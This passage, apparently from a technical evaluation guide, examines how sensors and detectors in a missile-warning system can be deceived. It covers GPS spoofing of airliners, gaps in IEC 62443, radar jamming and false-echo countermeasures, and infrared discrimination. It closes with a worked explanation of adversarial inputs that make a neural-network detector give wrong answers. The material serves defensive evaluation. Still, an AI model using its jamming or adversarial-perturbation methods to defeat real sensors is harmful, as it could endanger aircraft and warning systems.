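Forged GPS signals are an example of certified equipment being deceived from outside. The airliners affected are usually not the target. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), from CANSO, the association of air traffic control organisations, explains that they fly near conflict zones where somebody is interfering with satellite navigation for other reasons. The case still falls within the definition, which requires a human action that could affect the aircraft but doesn't require the aircraft to be the target.

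Counts of how often it happens differ because they measure different things:

- CANSO cites an industry workgroup's finding that jamming and spoofing incidents rose from an average of 300 a day in January 2024 to more than 3,000 a day in August. Workgroup material on the website of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, gives 1,500 flights a day for spoofing alone, up from 300 in the first half of the year.
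- IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, counts losses of GPS signal. They rose from 28 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to a provisional 57 in 2025. This mostly indicates jamming, since a spoofed receiver may go on reporting a position.
- Boeing recorded GPS symptoms on 90,532 of 305,510 flights by its 777s and 787s between June 2024 and May 2025, or about 30 percent, as Murphy (2026), in *GNSS RFI*, reports. Of the affected flights, 72 percent lost GPS, 19 percent had position errors and 9 percent had errors in the date or time.

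The position errors are the closest of these to successful deception, although some may have had other causes. They affected about 17,000 of the flights Boeing monitored, or roughly 1 in 18. Those flights were by long-range aircraft, so the rate may not hold for all air traffic.

Some of the forged positions set off false terrain warnings. An airliner's terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground and sounds a "pull up" warning if the aircraft seems about to hit something. If the position is false, the system may compare the flight path with the wrong part of the map. IATA lists both false and missing "pull up" warnings as possible results. These correspond to a missile warning system's false alarms and missed detections. The workgroup found that the terrain system still doesn't work correctly after the spoofing ends and the real GPS signal returns,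 and it called the number of false alerts "astounding".

According to an FAA presentation, pilots can't mute these spoken warnings or turn them down, and have to either ignore them or carry out a mandatory evasive manoeuvre. An unplanned climb in busy airspace is dangerous, but so is getting used to ignoring a warning that is usually false. The workgroup reported an "increasing normalization of risk" and feared that spoofing could undo decades of work on preventing crashes into terrain. An FAA guide for pilots lists mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed responses to alerts among the possible effects, according to RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide*. An opponent who wanted missile warning officers to stop believing their alarms would be trying to create the same mistrust, which in pilots may be a side effect of spoofing.

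Several systems on airliners compare GPS with other sensors, such as the inertial system, which tracks position from the aircraft's own movements. Murphy describes these checks as "Designed for signal failures" and their effectiveness as "unquantified for spoofing". Other systems do little or no checking, and many functions use the GPS date and time without checking them. Murphy's diagram also marks the other sensors as potential targets for attack. Requiring a satellite and a radar to agree is the same kind of cross-check, so an evaluator should ask whether anyone has measured how well it works against an opponent trying to defeat it.

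This experience isn't a fair test of DO-326A, because the 777, which entered service in 1995, and the original design of the 787 both predate it. But the FAA did impose cybersecurity conditions on the 787, and Boeing's data on recovery from position errors include 787s. Meeting an early requirement to keep intruders out of an aircraft's systems evidently didn't stop its GPS receiver from giving a wrong position.

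### How regulators responded

Regulators mostly responded with advice to pilots, software updates and new equipment standards. EASA issued a safety bulletin and has since revised it three times, and the FAA sent airlines a safety alert. The FAA also published a guide to interference and expanded it in March 2026. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* says the new version gives pilots more detail on recognising the signs, including time shifts, disagreements between position sources and false terrain warnings. In the guide, the FAA also asks pilots and operators to report suspected interference, a request that the US business aviation association stresses (NBAA, 2026).

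The European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL worked with EASA, IATA and ICAO on a joint action plan. Its task force identified false terrain warnings as the most severe danger in the cockpit and worked with manufacturers to speed up software updates and training. The plan also includes standard phrases for pilots and controllers, a handbook on falling back to ground-based navigation, and a longer-term move to receivers that use more satellite signals and can check whether some are authentic. According to Murphy, the standard for the new receivers was due for final review in December 2026 and publication in early 2027.

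Most of these measures treat spoofing as a problem of equipment performance and flight operations, and neither Murphy's presentation nor IATA's assessment mentions DO-326A. This suggests that the industry follows the environment reading in practice, although it doesn't prove what the definition means. The approach also makes sense because thousands of aircraft were already flying, and an airline can train its pilots much faster than a manufacturer can certify a new design.

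US government auditors have used both readings within a few months. In July 2026, GAO wrote that there had been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, the electronic systems that control and monitor an aircraft. There would have been thousands if forged GPS signals counted as cyberattacks. In September, GAO included spoofing and jamming among "spectrum-related cybersecurity threats" and found that the FAA had not finished assessing the risks and how to reduce them. The summary of GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* adds that the FAA lacked real-time monitoring for all such threats, so it could investigate incidents only after somebody reported them. A supplier who says a detector has suffered no successful cyberattacks could be using the narrower July meaning, so the customer should ask whether anyone counted the times it was fooled from outside.

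## What IEC 62443 requires of sensors

IEC 62443 is a series of security standards for industrial control systems, such as those that run refineries and power stations. The example detector is laid out much like one of these systems, with a sensor, a computer that interprets the readings and a screen for the operators, so a military customer could require the series in a contract. Unlike DO-326A, the series also covers buildings and networks on the ground. Separate parts set duties for the organisation that runs a system, the integrator that assembles it and the suppliers of its components.

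The requirements protect a reading after the sensor has taken it, but do very little to establish whether what the sensor measured was genuine.

### Zones, conduits and target levels

The part on system design, IEC 62443-3-2 from IEC (2020), sets out the procedure:

1. Define the system, including its perimeter and access points.
2. Divide it into zones, which are groups of equipment with common security needs, and conduits, which are the controlled communication paths between them.
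3. Assess the risk for each zone and conduit.
4. Set a target security level for each one.
5. Document the security requirements.

For the example detector, the satellite, the ground station, the radar site and the command post could each be a zone. *Secure Deployment of Industrial Communication Protocols* (FieldComm Group, ODVA, OPC Foundation and PROFIBUS & PROFINET International, 2026) explains that the integrator's choice of zone boundaries matters because equipment in a zone trusts the other equipment there to the degree that the zone's security level requires. For missile warning, that is a reason to keep satellite and radar processing in separate zones.

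The first step is the best place to bring up deception. An integrator will probably list network connections and maintenance ports as access points, but an evaluator could ask them to add the satellite's field of view. Otherwise, no one will have a reason to consider deception in the later steps.

### Security levels and SILs

The four security levels describe the attacker that the protection is meant to stop. ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles*, from an industry alliance that promotes the standard, defines them like this:

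| Level | Violation | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL 1 | Casual or coincidental | – | – | – | – |
| SL 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| SL 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| SL 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

A safety integrity level (SIL) instead depends on how much engineers need to reduce the risk, and it comes with a band of failure rates. A security level has no such band. Dragos' *Understanding ISA/IEC 62443*, a guide from a security company, calls security levels qualitative and the risk reduction in safety engineering quantitative. Leaving out the numbers avoids Ladkin's objection to putting probabilities on attacks, but it also means nobody can convert SL 3 into SIL 3 or into a share of attacks that will fail.

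The opponent in the example claim has a national missile programme, so the target should be SL 4. A supplier who offers an "SL 4" component still has to clarify whether that level applies to all seven groups of requirements, since a component can reach SL 4 for authentication and only SL 1 for system integrity. The supplier also has to clarify whether anyone has checked the installed system, because a component's capability level describes what it can do when properly configured, not the achieved level of the system in operation.

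### Three requirements and a false reading

IEC 62443-4-2 sets the requirements for components. CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft amendment to the European edition, specifies what an evaluator should check at each level. Three of the requirements come closest to addressing deception.

Suppose someone wants to shut down a chemical plant and points a heat gun at a temperature sensor. The vessel is at 80 °C, but the sensor reports 180 °C.

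| Requirement | What it demands | Differences between levels | Result for the 180 °C reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Device authentication (CR 1.2) | Components prove their identity to each other | Not required at SL 1; unique identities from SL 3 | Passes: the message came from the right sensor |
| Communication integrity (CR 3.1) | Data arrives unaltered | Proof of origin from SL 2 | Passes: 180 left the sensor and 180 arrived |
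| Input validation (CR 3.5) | The component withstands invalid data | None | Passes: 180 is a properly formatted number within the sensor's range |

The controller then shuts down a healthy plant. A staged heat source reaches the missile classifier in the same way, because the frame comes from the right satellite, is unaltered, and has only brightness values within the normal range.

Communication integrity is the only one of the three whose guidance mentions sensor readings. That guidance gives the example of measurement values that change between a sensor and a receiver, and it also counts replayed, reordered and injected data as violations. Replay matters for missile warning because old frames of a genuine test launch would make a convincing false alarm. But all of these violations happen after the sensor has taken its measurement.

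A supplier can meet the input validation requirement without checking whether a sensor's readings are physically plausible. The draft says accepted practice includes checking "semantics" as well as syntax and length, and a developer could reasonably take that to include rejecting a heat source that moves as no rocket could. But the examples are only out-of-range values, invalid characters and incomplete data. The requirement is also the same at all four security levels, so a customer who raises the target from SL 1 to SL 4 gets much stronger authentication but no stricter input validation.

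Two other requirements don't protect against deception. Under CR 3.6, a component must put its outputs into a predetermined state if an attack stops it from working normally, for instance by holding the last good value. A deceived detector keeps working normally, so this response isn't triggered. CR 3.11 requires locks, seals or hardened housings from SL 2 upwards, but a heat gun can deceive the detector without opening the housing.

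The tests in the draft have the same focus. One of the more advanced is customised fuzzing, in which testers bombard a component with unexpected data, sometimes for more than eight hours per interface. A product fails if it crashes or restarts. Passing is good evidence that unexpected data won't break the classifier's software, but little evidence that the classifier gives the right answer. An annex matches the requirements to more than two dozen threats, which include tampering with data in storage, in transit and during processing, but not false physical inputs.

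### The dispute over field devices

Joe Weiss, an engineer and member of ISA99, the International Society of Automation committee behind the standard, has argued for years that it neglects sensors. His complaint concerns the sensors, valves and motors at Levels 0 and 1 of the Purdue model, which engineers often use to number the layers of a plant, from physical equipment at the bottom to business systems at the top. In an interview with Lydon (2018), *Purdue Reference Model Level 0,1 field devices cybersecurity risks*, Weiss said that anyone with an ordinary handheld configuration tool could change a sensor's ID, and the controller could then no longer communicate with it. Such an attack would be hard to tell from a technician's mistake.

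In Control Global's *Critical infrastructures cannot be secured when process sensors are not secure* (2023), Weiss reports that data sheets for pressure sensors from four large manufacturers ran to more than 70 pages and never used the words "cyber", "security", "passwords", "authentication" or "encryption". In 2021, a working group on process safety compared a modern digital safety pressure sensor and its supporting equipment with IEC 62443-4-2. The sensor and equipment could not meet 69 of the 138 requirements. In Control Global's *The unaddressed cyber frontier* (2025), Weiss says such sensors fail "most" of the requirements, but 69 is exactly half. The articles also cite hundreds of sensor incidents, but these include accidents such as Three Mile Island, so the total doesn't show how often anyone attacks a sensor.

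ISA99 responded in 2017 with a working group, started by Weiss, to assess whether the series covered these devices adequately. According to Control Global's *Cybersecurity regulations assume a security posture for Level 0 devices*, the suppliers in the group acknowledged that older devices could not meet IEC 62443-4-2 and would need compensating controls, meaning that the equipment around them would have to protect them. The process safety group then took up that work. This is Weiss's account, and the committee doesn't appear to have published a formal reply.

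The factual part of the complaint is now hard to dispute. *Secure Deployment of Industrial Communication Protocols*, issued by four organisations in April 2026, reports that all the non-Ethernet protocols it examined lack authentication and integrity protection. It recommends isolating devices that use them on small networks, controlling physical access, and putting a secure gateway between them and everything else.

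Experts still disagree about how much this matters. Peterson (2018), in *Two real questions on the Weissian crusade*, says security specialists have always known that sensors are insecure and have put other work first. An attacker who can reach a sensor over the plant's network can probably do worse things more easily, and a secure sensor might not stop an attacker standing next to it. A Dragos analyst, whom Weiss quotes in Control Global's *Sensors and Sensibility*, adds that an intruder has to do many other things to make a manipulated sensor useful, and that defenders can detect those actions.

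These are good arguments for a factory, but they assume that the attacker needs access to the network or the site. An opponent who stages a heat source for a satellite never enters the network, so there is no intruder to detect, and no fence can enclose the region that the satellite watches. An opponent who controls the scene can change the physical quantity that the sensor measures, even though Weiss writes that "you cannot hack physics".

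The two sides agree more about checking the measurements. Peterson is much more optimistic about using machine learning to notice sensor values that don't make sense. Weiss describes a 2022 project at a factory where engineers tapped raw signals from the sensor wires. They found failed sensors and badly running pumps that looked normal on the operators' screens, because the system had filtered out the high-frequency data that revealed the problems. The old DSP satellites also discarded most of their data on board, so an evaluator should ask whether the example satellite discards anything that could expose a false scene.

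The February 2026 draft amendment doesn't resolve the dispute. It lists a sensor as an example of a "single purpose component" and renames compensating countermeasures "supporting measures", but its basic approach to simple devices is still to rely on the surrounding system. The amendment is meant to align the standard with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products.

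### How related standards divide the work

IEC 61511 requires a security risk assessment for process plants. According to the clauses collected in *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, the assessment must describe the devices, the threats (including intentional attacks on hardware and software), the possible consequences and their likelihood, and the measures taken. A note adds that the plant's operator usually has the necessary information and may therefore have to do the assessment. For missile warning, the customer would similarly know more than the supplier about what an opponent can do.

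Another clause of IEC 61511 requires developers to document how the program ensures "the correctness of field data", for example by comparing sensors, but only if the project's safety requirements call for it. The stated purpose of the comparison is to find more failures, not to catch deception.

The machinery specification IEC TS 63074 (IEC, 2023) applies IEC 62443 to the control systems that keep machines safe. It focuses on intentional malicious actions but leaves out intentional hardware manipulation, such as rewiring a sensor, exchanging a component or bypassing a safety device.

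The OPC Foundation, which maintains a widely used industrial communication standard, leaves security out of its safety specification. In its compliance tests, the foundation assumes that the underlying communication mechanisms are already secure, and it expects a threat and risk analysis under IEC 62443 for the final application. A supplier could therefore pass the OPC tests before anyone has analysed possible attacks. The evaluator should ask who did that analysis for the complete warning system.

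### Credit for the example detector

Suppose the ground station and its links achieve SL 4 in every group of requirements. The protection against each of the five routes would then look like this:

| Route | Most relevant requirements | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False or altered scene | Input validation, if the developers add physical checks | None from compliance alone |
| Forged or jammed signal | None that tests whether a radar echo is genuine | None |
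| Forged data on a link | Device authentication, communication integrity | Strong |
| Intrusion into the software | Multifactor login, software integrity checks, authenticated updates, zone boundaries | Strong |
| Poisoned training data | Authenticity checks on stored information | Good against tampering, none against misleading missile tests |

IEC 62443's requirements offer substantial protection against forged data. To inject frames into the satellite link, an outsider would first need to defeat the authentication, and replaying old frames should also fail. But this protection starts only where the checks begin. For example, an integrity check downstream of the faulty NORAD circuit of June 1980 would have accepted the circuit's wrong numbers as valid.

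The evaluator can also credit SL 4 with protection against intrusion, although SL 4 is a judgement about attackers and not a measured success rate. Results from penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, can strengthen the case for that credit. The supplier should show that the authenticity checks cover the stored training examples and their labels, because a developer might apply the checks only to the finished software.

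## Designing sensors to resist deception

Even an SL 4 rating for a ground station does not cover deception by a staged heat source or a forged radar echo. Military sensor designers have worked on such attacks since the Second World War, and unlike most writers of civil standards, they assume an opponent from the start. Their field, electronic protection, covers the design features and tactics that keep a sensor working under jamming and spoofing. Older books call it electronic counter-countermeasures (ECCM). The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020) renamed it electromagnetic protection in US doctrine.

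### Chaff and the cycle that followed

Allied bombers in the Second World War dropped huge quantities of metallised strips, code-named Window and now known as chaff. Each strip was about half as long as the wavelength of the German radars, which made it a strong reflector. The bombers still produced echoes, but radar operators could not distinguish them from the echoes of the strips. German engineers responded with a series of add-on devices called Laus ("louse").

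One lasting defense against chaff uses the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency when the reflecting object is moving. Chaff in the air soon drifts at the speed of the wind, so a radar that measures speed can distinguish it from an aircraft. This doesn't work above the atmosphere, where nothing slows the chaff and it travels alongside the warhead it is hiding.

Knowledge of the other side's equipment mattered as much as ingenuity. In February 1942, British paratroopers raided a German Würzburg radar at Bruneval in France and took key components back to Britain. Engineers worked out how the radar operated and adapted existing transmitters to broadcast noise on its frequencies. By the end of the war, most heavy bombers in the American Eighth Air Force carried two of these jammers.

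### Keeping false signals out of a radar

A jammer is most effective when it puts all its power on the frequency the radar is using. Frequency agility means changing that frequency often and unpredictably, so the jammer must spread its power across every frequency the radar might use next. If the radar can choose from a range 20 times as wide as a single pulse needs, only a twentieth of the jamming power affects each pulse. Echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, so against a stationary jammer this roughly doubles the distance at which the radar can detect a target (20^¼ ≈ 2.1).

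A more subtle opponent sends false echoes. IEEE's *Radar countermeasures* describes equipment that stores the radar's own pulses and sends back modified copies. A radar works out distance from the time an echo takes to return:

distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

If a jammer sends back a copy of the radar's pulse a thousandth of a second late, a false target appears 150 kilometres behind the jammer. To create a false target in front of itself, the jammer has to transmit before the radar's next pulse reaches it, so it must predict when that pulse will come and on what frequency. Varying the pulse timing makes the prediction fail. It doesn't prevent false targets behind the jammer, because the jammer can create those by waiting for each pulse to arrive before sending a copy.

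False signals can also come from the side. Every radar antenna has a main beam and many weaker sidelobes, which pick up signals from other directions. A strong signal in a sidelobe can look like a faint echo in the main beam, so a single transmitter could create false targets wherever the radar is pointing. Farina's chapter on electronic protection in Skolnik's *Radar Handbook* (1990) explains the usual remedy, sidelobe blanking. Designers add a small second antenna that is more sensitive than the main antenna's sidelobes but much less sensitive than its main beam. If a signal is stronger in the small antenna than in the main one, it must have come from the side, and the radar discards it.

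Blanking would leave the radar blind most of the time against continuous noise, so designers instead use sidelobe cancelling, which estimates the noise with several extra antennas and subtracts it. This requires at least one extra antenna per jammer. Farina writes that practical problems often limit the noise reduction to a factor of 100 to 1,000, though the method could in theory do much better.

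The radar also has to measure the target's direction. Some early tracking radars rotated a slightly off-centre beam and compared the strength of successive echoes. A jammer could vary the strength of its signal in time with the rotation and pull the antenna away from the target. Monopulse radars compare the same pulse in several beams at once, so changes from one pulse to the next don't affect the result. Farina describes another jamming method, in which jammers on separate aircraft take turns transmitting within one beam, which can make a tracking radar lose the target's direction.

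A false echo that gets past all of this must still appear to move like a real object. One check compares two measurements of speed. If a target's distance shrinks by 5 kilometres every second, its Doppler shift should also correspond to 5 kilometres per second. In a crude false echo, the delay changes but the frequency isn't shifted to match, although the copying equipment that IEEE describes can alter both.

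Missiles are subject to a stricter check because they spend most of their flight coasting. Above the atmosphere, with the engines off, the energy per kilogram stays constant:

energy = v²/2 − GM/r

Here v is the missile's speed, r is its distance from the centre of the Earth, and GM is a constant for the Earth's gravity. A track whose speed changes in a way that alters this number can't be a coasting missile. An opponent can calculate a path that passes this test, but imitating one is harder when the other protections work. If the radar blanks its sidelobes and measures bearing by monopulse, false echoes should appear only in the transmitter's direction. A transmitter on a ship would therefore have great difficulty producing a track that crosses the sky.

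### Constant false alarm rate processing

A radar's data sheet may list a "constant false alarm rate" (CFAR). The term covers only changes in the level of background noise, although it sounds like a guarantee against false alarms in general.

A fixed detection threshold produces many more false alarms when noise rises. In the simplest noise model, the power in each radar cell (a small interval of distance) follows an exponential distribution, and the chance that noise alone exceeds a threshold *T* is e^(−*T*/average noise). A threshold 13.8 times the average gives one false alarm per million cells. If rain doubles the average noise, the rate rises to one per thousand.

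CFAR processing lets the threshold follow the noise. For each cell, the software averages the power in *M* neighbouring cells, skipping the closest ones in case the target spills into them. It then multiplies this average by a factor *a*. *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025) gives the standard formulas:

- *T* = *a* × average power of the *M* neighbouring cells
- *a* = *M* × (*P*^(−1/*M*) − 1), where *P* is the false alarm probability the designer wants

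The noise level doesn't appear in the formula for *a*. If the noise doubles, the average and the threshold both double, and the false alarm rate stays the same.

Averaging neighbouring cells reduces sensitivity somewhat, because the average of a few cells is only an estimate of the noise level. For one false alarm per million, *a* is 29.8 with 10 neighbours and 15.7 with 56, compared with 13.8 if the noise level were known exactly. With 10 neighbours, a target has to be about twice as strong as in that ideal case. Using more neighbours helps only while they all have the same kind of background. Trunk, in another chapter of Skolnik, suggests using enough cells to keep the loss below about 25 percent, but none more than a nautical mile from the cell being tested.

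The formula for *a* also depends on the exponential model. If one cell in 1,000 contains a spike of interference far above the average, the radar will raise about one false alarm per 1,000 cells, even if the designer set *P* to one in a million. *Restoring CFAR Validity for Single-Channel IoT Sensor Streams* (2026) found an extreme mismatch with this model in small connected sensors. Their noise followed a narrow bell curve, and the textbook formula put the threshold about 54 standard deviations above the mean. Ordinary noise would almost never reach that level, so the actual false alarm rate depended entirely on interference such as mains hum.

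A second target among the neighbouring cells causes the opposite error, because it raises the average and can hide the first. Trunk cites calculations in which a neighbour of similar strength keeps the chance of detection well below 100 percent, however strong both echoes are. Designers can discard the largest neighbours before averaging. They can also rank the cells by strength instead of averaging them, which works for any noise distribution if successive samples are independent. However, ranking requires a target to be about 2 decibels (nearly 60 percent) stronger, and it still tends to hide targets that are close together. *Multi-Target Detection for Cognitive MIMO Radar Networks* (2025) presents a test that maintains its false alarm rate when the noise is largely unknown, but this test also depends on stated assumptions about how the noise behaves.

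Farina states that CFAR does not protect against countermeasures. It stops false alarms from overloading the computer by making the radar less able to detect targets. If a jammer raises the noise in every cell a hundredfold, the threshold also rises a hundredfold. The false alarm rate stays the same, but the radar's detection range falls to less than a third of what it was. A strong false echo in a single cell exceeds the threshold just as a real one would. The evaluator should therefore give CFAR no credit against either kind of deception in the example claim.

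### Telling a missile from a fire

An infrared satellite sends out no pulses, so its designers can't vary frequency or timing to detect a fake signal. They have to rely on properties that distinguish a burning rocket from other hot things, and they mainly use three.

Colour is the quickest property to measure. A plume is brightest in a few narrow bands, whereas hot ground, burning metal and sunlit cloud give off a broader spread of wavelengths. If a plume is twice as bright in band A as in band B, and a forest fire is half as bright in A as in B, the ratio A/B separates them. Distance doesn't change the ratio, because both bands dim in the same proportion as the source gets farther away. But air absorbs some bands more than others, so a missile's ratio changes as it climbs. Burning gas at an oil well is harder to exclude this way because, like a rocket, it produces hot water vapour and carbon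 dioxide.

Tracking brightness over time helps a sensor distinguish sources of similar colour. A decoy flare brightens quickly and burns out, often within seconds, while a gas flare at an oil well may burn for months. A large rocket burns for a few minutes, and its brightness changes when one stage drops away and the next ignites.

The third property is motion. A missile that accelerates at 20 metres per second squared travels 36 kilometres in a minute (½ × 20 × 60²). An airliner flying at 250 metres per second covers 15 kilometres in the same time, and a fire on the ground barely moves. But a single satellite measures only direction, so a missile climbing straight towards it seems almost stationary at first. A second satellite viewing the missile from a different angle can provide the height.

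Colour, duration and acceleration are most useful when checked together, because a flare with the right colour must still last long enough and accelerate to pass. A real rocket with a harmless payload would pass all three checks.

Designers also have to decide what the software does with an event that fails a check. If it deletes every event with the wrong colour ratio, an opponent can hide a real launch by changing the plume's colour. A safer design lowers the event's score, or reports the event but marks it as odd, although this gives duty officers more doubtful alarms to sort through.

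### What each choice costs

| Design choice | Sensitivity | Delay | Complexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New frequency for every pulse | Loses the Doppler processing that separates moving targets from clutter | None | Transmitter and receiver must cover a wide band |
| Sidelobe blanking | Sometimes discards a real target | None | Second antenna and receiver |
| Longer look in one direction to overcome noise | Better in that direction | Later detection everywhere else | Low |
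| CFAR processing | Loses weak targets, and more of them with few neighbouring cells | None | Low |
| Second infrared band | May leave less light for each band | None | More detectors, filters and calibration |
| More frames before an alarm | Better against brief glints, worse for short rocket burns | One frame interval per extra frame | More memory and tracking software |

Designers can work around some of these drawbacks. A radar can keep one frequency for a short batch of pulses and then change it, which preserves Doppler processing but gives a fast jammer time to find the new frequency. Designers can also build an antenna with very weak sidelobes, but it has to be larger and more expensive for the same beam width.

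A detector that requires an event to pass every check will miss more real launches. If each of three independent checks passes 98 percent of real launches, only 94 percent will pass all three (0.98³). The claim for the example detector requires 99 percent, so each check would have to pass about 99.7 percent. The checks must also fit within the 60 seconds that the claim allows. At one frame every five seconds, waiting for 12 frames would use nearly all of that time.

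### Secrecy, reserved modes and updates

A listener can usually pick up a radar's pulses from far beyond the distance at which the radar would detect the listener, because the pulses travel only one way to reach the listener but must travel out and back for the radar to receive an echo. An opponent can therefore record in peacetime every frequency and timing pattern that the radar uses.

For this reason, armed forces hold some settings in reserve. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wartime reserve modes are characteristics and procedures that help if opposing commanders don't know or understand them beforehand, but could be exploited or neutralised if known in advance. The secrecy makes evidence about these modes harder to obtain, because crews can't practise openly with them and only people with the right clearance can inspect the test results. A reserved mode may also have been used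 much less than the everyday ones, so any record of trouble-free operation is weak evidence of its reliability.

Equipment also has to change when the opponent's does. The Joint Chiefs describe a process called reprogramming, which covers electronic warfare equipment and systems that sense targets:

1. Intelligence staff collect signals, identify changes and check that each one is a real new capability and not a malfunction or an error in collection.
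2. Technical staff assess how the change affects friendly equipment, and the service that uses the equipment decides how to respond.
3. Specialists create the response and verify it with simulations, bench tests or trials on a test range.
4. Units around the world put it into effect.

The response may be a change of tactics, software or hardware. Commanders usually consider tactics first because changing software or hardware takes longer. The check in the first step also matters because an opponent could stage misleading signals, just as it could with training data.

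Certification slows this down. The evidence in a DO-178C file applies to one controlled version of the software, so after a change the developers have to work out what it affects and repeat the relevant checks. A commander could then have to choose between an old version with complete evidence and a new one that recognises the latest deception. The verification in step 3 tests combat effectiveness, so it might not reveal that an update had made the detector slower to report an ordinary launch.

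Developers can reduce the conflict by separating the parts of the software that change often from the rest. Many software updates in the military process alter lookup tables or libraries of known threats. Under certain conditions, DO-178C allows developers to verify a file of parameters separately from the program that reads it. A supplier could therefore test the program across a permitted range of values and later supply new values within that range. For the example detector, the file might contain the alarm threshold and the limits for the colour and motion checks.

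This works poorly for the classifier itself. Its learned parameters could also be stored in a file, but changing them can alter the response to any scene, including scenes unrelated to the new deception. An evaluator should therefore treat a retrained classifier as new software. The supplier would then need tests quick enough to repeat after every retraining and broad enough to catch a loss of performance elsewhere. The update channel also needs strong protection, because frequent updates give an intruder more opportunities.

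The time available to update sensors may be getting shorter. IEEE describes a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that aimed to generate countermeasures against unfamiliar radars automatically, in real time and without advance programming. This does not prove that fielded jammers can do so, but against one that could, an update that took even a week would arrive after the battle.

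### How much the tradition can prove

Farina cites a list of 150 electronic protection techniques, most of which counter a deception that someone had already used or thought of. A supplier who has implemented all 150 has shown diligence, but the number of techniques doesn't indicate how often a new deception would succeed.

There is also no accepted way to quantify the contest between countermeasures and protection, and Farina acknowledges a "lack of theory" for doing so. The common substitute is to calculate how far a radar can detect a target under jamming and how much of the lost range each protection technique restores. This measure is useful against noise but has no obvious equivalent for a false track, which the radar may detect at full range and report with high confidence.

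Few results are published, because a country that announced which deceptions its radars resist would also tell opponents which ones to avoid. Public sources explain how sidelobe blanking works, but not how often it has worked in a particular early-warning radar against a capable opponent. Many of the techniques also come from air defence and weapon guidance, so their record there may not apply to missile warning. An evaluator with clearance should ask for success rates by type of deception. One without clearance has to treat the list of techniques as a description of the design, not as evidence of how well it performs.

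### What carries over to a learned detector

Protections in the antenna and transmitter act before the data reaches any classifier. Frequency agility, varied timing, sidelobe blanking and monopulse therefore remain useful whether an engineer wrote the detection rule or an algorithm learned it. The physical checks carry over to a learned rule only if developers preserve the measurements those checks need.

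Developers can easily lose those measurements. They often rescale images so that a network trains more smoothly, which can remove the absolute brightness. They might merge two infrared bands into one picture, or pass the classifier a finished radar track without the Doppler measurement that could have contradicted it. Even a network that receives every measurement may not use them all. If brightness alone separates nearly all the launches in the training data from the fires, the network can perform well in training without learning how missiles accelerate. An engineer writing the rule by hand could explicitly require plausible motion.

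A classifier that combines all the evidence into one score might also let a very plume-like colour outweigh a path that no missile could follow, and duty officers would see only the high total. The simplest remedy is to calculate the physical checks outside the classifier and show their results alongside its score. Developers can also test whether the classifier uses motion by shuffling the frames of a recorded launch. If the score hardly changes, the classifier has not learned that a missile climbs and accelerates. Deliberate attacks on the classifier need separate tests.

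Learned detectors can also lose the limited guarantee that CFAR provides. *CFARnet* (2022) notes that conventional detectors usually keep the same false alarm rate when the noise level changes, while existing learned detectors did not. A network that produces one false alarm per million in quiet conditions might produce many more in noisy ones, even if its average false alarm rate on the test data is acceptable.

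Developers can train a neural network detector to keep a constant false alarm rate. *Learning to Detect with Constant False Alarm Rate* (2022) adds a penalty during training whenever the network's scores for pure noise are distributed differently at different noise levels. The paper compares this network with an ordinary one and with a classical test, on simulated signals of unknown strength in noise of unknown strength. The classical test did well in the Gaussian noise it was designed for. In non-Gaussian noise, both networks detected targets significantly better than the classical test, and the network with the penalty also kept its false alarm rate nearly constant.

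This is a good reason not to reject learned detectors outright, since real backgrounds seldom match the textbook model. But the penalty covers only the kinds of noise that developers simulate in training. A jammer that produces a different kind could still change the false alarm rate. The penalty also doesn't cover staged heat sources, because they aren't noise.

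## Testing a learned detector against adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is designed to make a learned detector give a wrong answer. It can differ so little from an ordinary input that it would not fool a person. Osahor and Nasrabadi (2021), in *Deep adversarial attack on target detection systems*, made small changes to infrared images that caused a neural network to miss targets an expert could still recognise. A detector that has done well on thousands of recorded scenes may still fail on an adversarial one, so the evaluator needs results from tests in which somebody has tried hard to make the detector fail.

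### How the search works

The attacker starts with an input *x*, such as a frame showing a sunlit cloud, whose correct answer is *y*. The detector is *f*, and the loss *L* measures how wrong its answer is. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible, within a set *S* of permitted changes:

δ* = the δ in *S* that maximises L(f(x + δ), y)

In laboratory work, *S* usually means that no pixel may change by more than a small amount. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit for its main attacks at 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale, or about 3 percent. An attacker who knows the network's internal numbers can calculate how changing each pixel affects the loss. They then change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, trim any change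 that exceeds the limit, and repeat. Without that knowledge, an attacker can submit many candidates, see how each one scores, and base the next ones on the best.

A simple detector shows why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose it multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the results and reports a missile if the total is above zero. Every weight is +0.02 or −0.02, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a particular cloud scores −0.6. The attacker brightens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.005 and darkens each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. One such change adds only 0.0001 to the score, but all of them together add 1.0:

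10,000 × 0.02 × 0.005 = 1.0

The cloud now scores 0.4, and the detector reports a missile. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.01 (√10,000 × 0.0001), because most of the changes would cancel out. The search therefore moves the score about 100 times as far as random noise would, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of pixels. Neural networks aren't linear, but over small changes they are often close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

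### Digital and physical changes

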